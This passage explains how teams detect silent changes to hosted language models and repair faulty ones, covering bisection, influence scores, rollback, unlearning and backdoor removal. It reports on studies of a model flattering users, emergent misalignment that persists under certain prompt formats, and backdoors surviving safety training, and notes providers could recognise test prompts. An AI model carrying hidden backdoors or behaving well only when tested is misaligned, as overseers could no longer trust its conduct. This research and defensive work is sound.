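Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. B3IT uses "border inputs", prompts for which two word fragments are almost tied as the most likely reply.

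A model gives each fragment a score, $z$, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how often it picks a lower-scoring one. With two leading fragments, $A$ and $B$, the chance of $A$ is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}$$

If the scores are exactly tied, each fragment appears half the time. Suppose an update then raises $A$'s score by 0.01, a change far too small to notice in ordinary use. At a temperature of 1, the chance of $A$ rises only to 50.25%, but at 0.001 it rises to 99.995%.

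Scores can tie exactly because computers round them, and small fluctuations on the server can tip a close result either way. To find border inputs, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those whose replies differed. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The reference set contains 50 replies to each of up to five border inputs, for which the model is about equally likely to give either of two replies. Each later check collects three more replies per input. If both replies are still equally likely, the three replies to one input will all be the same 25% of the time. The test uses several inputs because this would happen for all five only about 0.1% of the time.

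In a trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One fell on the date that Together AI's public changelog gives for the Mistral redirection. Border inputs depend on the particular model, so the tester may have to find new ones after a change.

### Measuring the distance between answers

Leshin and colleagues built a system called Stability Monitor, which uses one fixed set of prompts for every model. It sends 800 short requests and converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies are close together. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the old replies, $X$, and the new ones, $Y$:

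$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are further replies from the same samples. If the average distance is 1.0 between two old replies, 1.0 between two new ones, and 1.3 between an old and a new one, then $E$ is 0.6. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be equal and $E$ should be close to zero.

The system adds up the distances across all prompts and shuffles the replies to test whether chance could explain the total. It repeats this every few hours and combines the evidence from successive checks. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest replies the new reference.

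In controlled tests, the system needed only one check to detect a different model, a newer version, different serving software or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that a hardware failure had forced it to switch suppliers.

### Access, cost and sensitivity

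B3IT shows how little an hourly check can cost. It sends 15 requests, each with about 1.5 word fragments of input and one of output. At the GPT-4.1 prices used in both of Chauvin's studies, $3 per million fragments of input and $12 per million of output, a year of hourly checks costs

$$15\times\frac{1.5\times 3+1\times 12}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 24\times 365\approx 2.17\ \text{dollars}$$

| Test | What the tester needs to see | Yearly cost of hourly checks | Sensitivity in controlled tests |
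|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | Reliable when someone had removed half the weights, but not for smaller removals |
| Single-token probability | Probabilities | $0.14 | One step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | First word fragment | About $2.20 | One step of fine-tuning, a little less reliably |
| Stability Monitor | Text | At least $115 (estimate) | Temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 checks |

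The $0.14 covers one request an hour, and the $146 covers one answer per prompt an hour, so each test needs several hours of samples to produce a result. Running a full single-token test every hour, with ten new requests each time, would cost about $1.40 a year. The estimate for Stability Monitor assumes requests as short as B3IT's, so its real cost is probably several times higher. The sensitivity results come from different experiments, so they don't strictly rank the methods.

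For the shop, B3IT seems the best first choice because it is cheap and needs only the model's text output. It can still fail if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first visible word may come long after the first one the model produced.

### What an alarm can't tell the customer

These tests detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. A new chip could trigger the same alarm as a dangerous change in the model's behavior. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the fragments differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits up words.

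Very sensitive tests must also guard against false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year, whereas Chauvin and colleagues found fewer than one suspected change per endpoint per year. They therefore reported a change only when $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In the B3IT trial, a change had to last at least four days to be reported. These rules make an alarm more believable, but the live monitors would miss some small or brief changes that the methods can detect in the laboratory.

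A fault that affects only some requests is especially easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a check with 15 independent requests would have had an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and one odd reply would have looked like noise. The tests also can't detect changes outside the API, like those in Claude Code in 2026, and a provider could recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them constant.

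After an alarm, the shop should run its regression set and compare the results with answers stored before the change, because it may no longer be able to query the old version. It should also run the set on a schedule. Customer complaints are worth tracking too, since users noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic's tests detected them.

### Why providers don't always give notice

Some changes are too urgent to announce in advance. If OpenAI had needed to give notice before correcting the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the harmful version would have stayed in use for longer. Warning customers about a weakness before fixing it could also help attackers exploit it. OpenAI says it reroutes suspicious requests for safety, because GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model it treats as having high cybersecurity capability.

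Providers also make changes for more ordinary reasons, such as to replace broken hardware, adopt faster software or cut costs. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. That would be hard to put into practice. In November 2025, Stability Monitor recorded a change at nearly every check of one model hosted by DeepInfra, and a customer notified each time would soon stop reading the notices. But the same model was completely stable when served by Moonshot, its developer, so constant variation is avoidable.

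A more workable rule would cover changes to the weights, the numerical precision, the standing instructions and the model that handles a request. Urgency can justify making such a change without warning, but not keeping it secret afterwards. OpenAI has used more visible methods for some safety measures. According to a notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, API customers who lose access over suspicious activity will receive an error code. An error interrupts the customer's software, but it is much easier to investigate than a weaker answer under the usual model name.

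## Finding the cause and undoing the harm

When a system gets worse, a team has to stop the harm and find the cause, often in that order. OpenAI, for example, began rolling back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users before it published an explanation. But a team that never finds the cause may build it into the next version.

### Searching the change history

Suppose the shop's records list 64 changes between the last version known to work and the faulty one in use. The quickest way to find the cause is bisection, which halves the list of possible causes with each test. The team first rebuilds the system as it stood after change 32 and tests it. If the fault is there, the cause is among the first 32 changes, and otherwise it is among the last 32. Repeating this on the remaining changes finds the cause in six tests.

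Bisection takes little compute for prompt edits but a lot for training data, because each test needs a new training run. It also depends on reliable tests. If a search takes six tests and each is right 90% of the time, all six will be right only 53% of the time. Small faults are harder to test for reliably. If rude replies have risen from 2% to 4%, a team needs about 1,100 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

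Bisection also relies on a fault staying visible after it enters the system. At Anthropic, a workaround hid an older bug for months. Bisection would have led engineers to the change that removed the workaround, and they would still have had to find the bug.

If all the changes went into a single training run, the team can't search through them in order, but it can leave out one component, retrain, and see whether the fault disappears. Murray and colleagues used this method to trace Tülu 3's denial of true facts to about 250 examples. Each version the team tests needs several training runs with different seeds.

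### When several changes share the blame

Leaving out one component at a time can miss the cause when several changes produce the harm together. In the simplified example of the GPT-4o rewards, the flattering answer wins once user approval has a weight above 0.4. Suppose three changes each add 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Any one alone is harmless because it gives a weight of only 0.25, but removing any one from the finished model leaves a weight of 0.5, so the model still flatters. A team that tested each change by adding it alone and by removing it from the finished model would therefore wrongly conclude that none of the three contributes to the harm.

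When fewer changes contribute to the harm, the same search can lead the team to blame whichever change it removes first. The shop changed its prompt and its training data together, so it has four combinations to test. These invented figures show how often the assistant wrongly refuses a refund.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old training data | 2% | 3% |
| New training data | 3% | 11% |

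If the two effects simply added up, the new system would wrongly refuse 4% of refunds. The other seven percentage points come from the combination. Restoring either the old prompt or the old data would bring the rate down to 3%, but the other change would stay in the system, and a later prompt edit could cause the fault again.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. The team can instead start from the old version and add the changes one by one, leaving each in place, until the fault returns, which takes at most ten runs. This identifies only the last change that contributed, and adding them in another order might have identified a different one. The team then has to remove the earlier changes in turn to see which ones are also needed to produce the fault.

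### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A dataset can contain millions of examples, far too many to retrain without each one. Data attribution estimates which of them are responsible for a given output. One common measure, the influence score, estimates how much less likely the output would be if one example had been missing from training. For a training example $x$ and an output $q$, it is

$$I(x,q)=\nabla\ell(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x)$$

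The two $\nabla\ell$ terms show how the loss on $q$ and on $x$ changes with each weight, as in the estimate of a single training step. The new term, $H$, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move in each direction. Dividing by $H$ gives more importance to directions in which the weights can move without raising that loss much. A high positive score means that training on $x$ probably made $q$ more likely.

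A large model has too many weights to calculate $H$ exactly, so researchers approximate it. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Its method stored 334 GiB of data and took less than four minutes to score every example against 1,000 outputs. An earlier method needed 1,815 GiB and 18 minutes. Neither time includes the initial pass over the training data, which can take a lot of computation.

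The scores are only moderately accurate. To check them, the researchers removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained a small model with 50 different seeds for each removal. Including the runs with nothing removed, this took 2,550 training runs. The average rank correlation between the scores and the real effects was 0.40, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The researchers didn't test the method on a full pre-training dataset.

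Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, asked whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular fact or point of grammar, so they knew where the knowledge came from. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the fact or point of grammar. Earlier studies they cite found that keyword search was better at finding documents that state a given fact. A team tracing a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" should therefore search the text first.

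Even an accurate score for each example can mislead, because examples can substitute for one another. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. The researchers then removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained.

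| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the highest scores | About 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest scores | Almost 55% |

The scores were clearly informative, since the choice of examples made a difference of almost 15 points. But removing the worst fifth hardly repaired the model, because a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full effect, and removing any fifth left far more than that. Deleting a single example would have made no detectable difference. The scores also worked less well when they came from a different model.

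Correcting the influential examples may work better than deleting them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence scores to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the models' behaviour much more, and also had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. The scores are therefore useful for planning a repair, but this result doesn't prove that the original examples caused the fault, because the rewritten answers taught the models something new.

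Attribution can also identify text that is related to a fault but not enough to cause it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced internal features linked with misalignment back to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

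Methods can also disagree because they estimate different things. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that data seen late in training has more influence. One method might therefore estimate an example's average contribution when the data is reshuffled, while another estimates its contribution to one particular model, given the order in which that model saw the data. A team investigating an incident usually wants the estimate for the particular model, while a team choosing data for the next model wants the average.

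The safest use of influence scores is to choose which examples to read. The team can then retrain the model without the whole group of suspicious examples to see whether the fault goes away. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this kind of check, in which researchers rank the examples and test the ranking by retraining.

### Instructions and rollback

The easiest repair is to add an instruction to the prompt, which a team can do within minutes. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the fault can return wherever the instruction is missing. For example, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, but this didn't help people using the same model outside Codex.

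Biderman and colleagues criticise this approach, using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 as an example. The model drew mostly white men when asked for a "CEO", and OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained. The researchers also describe how Google Photos labelled Black people as apes. After failing for years to fix this, Google switched off primate recognition.

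These are good arguments against leaving a patch in place permanently, but weaker ones against using it in an emergency, because finding the cause can take weeks and an instruction can protect people in the meantime.

Rollback takes little more work if the team has kept the old version ready to run. The team doesn't need to understand the faulty change to remove it this way, but it also loses every improvement made since. If the shop restores the whole "before" column of its change record, the assistant will again give customers the old refund policy. The shop will have to send refund requests to staff until it has a repaired version.

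Sometimes a team has no usable earlier version to return to. The provider may have retired the old snapshot, or the team may have deleted its own copy to save storage. A company that relies on someone else's model can reduce this risk by testing a replacement from another provider before it needs one.

The old version may also be unsafe. If the update closed a security hole, going back reopens it. A company that went back from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7 to recover the older model's business skills would also bring back the training that Anthropic linked to dishonesty.

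The systems around the model may have changed as well. Suppose the new version gives risk scores on a different scale, and a hospital has reset its ward alarm thresholds to match. Restoring only the old model would make the alarms go off at the wrong levels of risk. The hospital would also have to restore the old thresholds and any prompts or output formats that staff had adapted to the new version. A team can find such problems early by running the old version on a sample of current requests every few weeks.

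### Further fine-tuning

If rollback isn't possible, the team can train the faulty model on good examples. OpenAI tried this in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), using a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 30 steps of fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code, the model gave no misaligned answers on the test.

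The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), gives slightly different figures: 35 steps and 0.1% misaligned answers, which amounted to one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Persona selection would predict this, since a few examples of good conduct could make the model more likely to act as the careful assistant again.

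On a wider range of tests, every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some were still more common than they were originally after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. It seems to have stopped generalising from the bad lesson without fully unlearning it. The researchers warned that their result doesn't show that light fine-tuning can fix other types of misalignment.

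Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that some of the damage can remain hidden. They also started with GPT-4o models trained on insecure code, then fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After training on all 10,000 examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in either case.

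The repair clearly helped, but a 0.41% rate of misaligned answers is low enough to miss easily. If misaligned answers occur independently at that rate, a test of 100 answers has a 66% chance of containing none, even when the tester uses the right format. A programming assistant would receive prompts in that format all day.

The result also qualifies the earlier finding that giving a good reason for the insecure code in training data prevents broad misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for a security course still passed the standard test, but when the researchers phrased the questions like the course requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompts.

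### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private records or dangerous instructions. Most methods use a short training run to make the model worse at reproducing that material, ideally without changing anything else.

Unlearning often leaves the material it was meant to remove in the model's weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that, when unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, researchers recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method they tested on knowledge from pre-training.

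In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with newer methods. One method lowered a model's accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and brief retraining restored it to about 77%. The retraining used the unwanted text itself, so some of the recovery could be ordinary learning.

When forgotten content returns after training on a different subject, the model is much less likely to have simply learned it from the new data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that forgotten content came back after fine-tuning on harmless data, even when the subject was different. They describe earlier work in which forgotten knowledge about business returned after training on other fields, such as chemistry. A company could therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning in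 a routine update. Yoon and colleagues made this less likely by paraphrasing the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it.

Testing a model's answers can't show whether unlearning has removed the targeted material. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse while the model's internal representations stay largely intact. Stronger unlearning, especially many requests in a row, can also ruin the model's other abilities, sometimes permanently. In one case, a model seemed to have lost the targeted material for good without wider damage, but Xu and colleagues describe this as exceptionally hard to achieve.

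Unlearning is still useful when the provider keeps control of the weights. A user who can only send prompts can't retrain the model, and the provider can check each update for signs that the unlearned material has returned. Unlearning offers much weaker protection once other people can download the weights.

### Backdoors that outlast repairs

Backdoors are an even harder case. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive standard safety training. A developer might therefore put a model through this training, see it behave well on every test, and release it with the backdoor still working.

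Later results confirm the problem but also show progress. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares several repairs on two models with about four billion weights each. The table gives averages over six planted backdoors, with results for the Gemma model in the last two columns.

| Repair | Backdoor still worked: Gemma | Backdoor still worked: Qwen | Loss of ability | Rise in harmful answers |
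|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | 65.4% | None | 1.4 points |
| CROW, fine-tuning with an added constraint | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 19.8 points |
| NEEDLE, a direct edit to the weights | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.0 points |

Fine-tuning on clean data worked much better on some backdoors than on others. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but made the model less capable and much more likely to give harmful answers. Kim and colleagues found that the internal direction linked to the backdoor overlapped with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, which likely explains such side effects. Their method removes the backdoor while protecting the refusal directions.

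NEEDLE only works if the team already knows the trigger. A team that has traced an incident may know it, but a company that has just downloaded a model usually won't.

Removing a known backdoor may help against unknown ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to ignore one trigger could also disable others, while the same amount of training on clean text alone did not. But the benefit was uneven, and backdoors that produced a fixed sentence generally survived the removal of other types.

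*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a two-step defence that erased about 56% of planted backdoors in the first step and almost all the rest in the second. In models with up to four backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. Eight survived, and a team that didn't know they existed would have no easy way to find them.

### Retraining from clean data

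Retraining without the bad data is the most thorough repair, because the new weights were never trained on it. The shop can afford to remove the faulty conversations, go back to its March base model and fine-tune again. But if the fault is in the base model, only its developer can retrain it, at far greater expense.

A developer that saved copies of the model during training may not need to retrain it from the beginning. If the bad data first appeared 80% of the way through, the developer can resume from a copy saved just before that point and repeat the last fifth without that data. This requires a record of when each part of the data was used.

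Retraining removes the influence of only the bad data that the team has identified. If another model learned from that data and then wrote some of the remaining training examples, those examples may reintroduce its influence. The retrained model also needs the same full comparison as any other new version.

### What no change to the model can undo

These repairs don't reach the copies and fine-tuned versions of a model that other people hold. Kim and colleagues point out that such models often circulate without their training data, so the next user may be unable to tell that a fault affects their model.

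The image dataset LAION-5B shows how long harmful entries can stay in a training dataset. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion web addresses with captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, or about one in every 2.6 million.

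Withdrawing the list did not delete the images people had already downloaded, and cleaning it did not alter the models already trained on them, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that anyone can download and modify. The Stanford researchers thought the illegal images had probably influenced such models, but had not measured how much. They recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but copies remained on people's own computers.

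People who had kept LAION's old list could compare it with the cleaned release and delete any entries missing from the new version. New models could also train on the cleaned version. But the release helps only if people holding old copies choose to act.

Published text is just as hard to recall. Journals, for example, have to correct or retract papers one at a time. Changing the model won't correct past decisions about people, but someone can often review them. The shop can pay a refund that it wrongly refused, and a lender can reconsider an application. A hospital can call back a patient after a missed diagnosis, but treatment may no longer work.

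### Deciding when a repair is complete

Before calling a repair complete, the team should check more than whether the original complaint has stopped. It should first repeat the failing cases, rewording them and trying each one several times. It should then run the regression set and the tests on unrelated subjects, under every serving setting that customers use. The results of *Conditional misalignment* suggest adding ordinary questions in the style of the bad training data. For the shop, that means questions about deliveries or opening hours written in the format of the 400 refund conversations.

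Some of these tests need repeating after every later update, because fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back unlearned material. If the team used an instruction or a filter as a temporary patch, it should also test the repaired model without the patch, which could be hiding a failed repair.

The change record shows whom to notify, starting with the people who run systems that use the model's output. Developers of models built on the faulty one need to know which version is affected, what the fault does and how to test for it. If the weights are public, the notice should include the file's hash so that anyone can identify a copy, even if it has been renamed. A public notice is the only way to reach users that the team doesn't know about. The company should directly contact customers who may have lost something, since many won't know that a refusal was a mistake.

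The review of past decisions should cover the whole period when the fault was active, which may have begun long before anyone noticed it. Suppose the shop's assistant was faulty for ten days and handled 600 refund requests a day, refusing 1,500 and approving 4,500 in total. Reading every conversation at two minutes each would take 200 hours. Staff could instead read all 1,500 refusals in 50 hours and a random 300 of the approvals in another ten. If they find no mistakes among the 300, they can be 95% confident that the fault affected fewer than about 1% of the approvals, or 45 customers. If they find even a few, they should read the rest.
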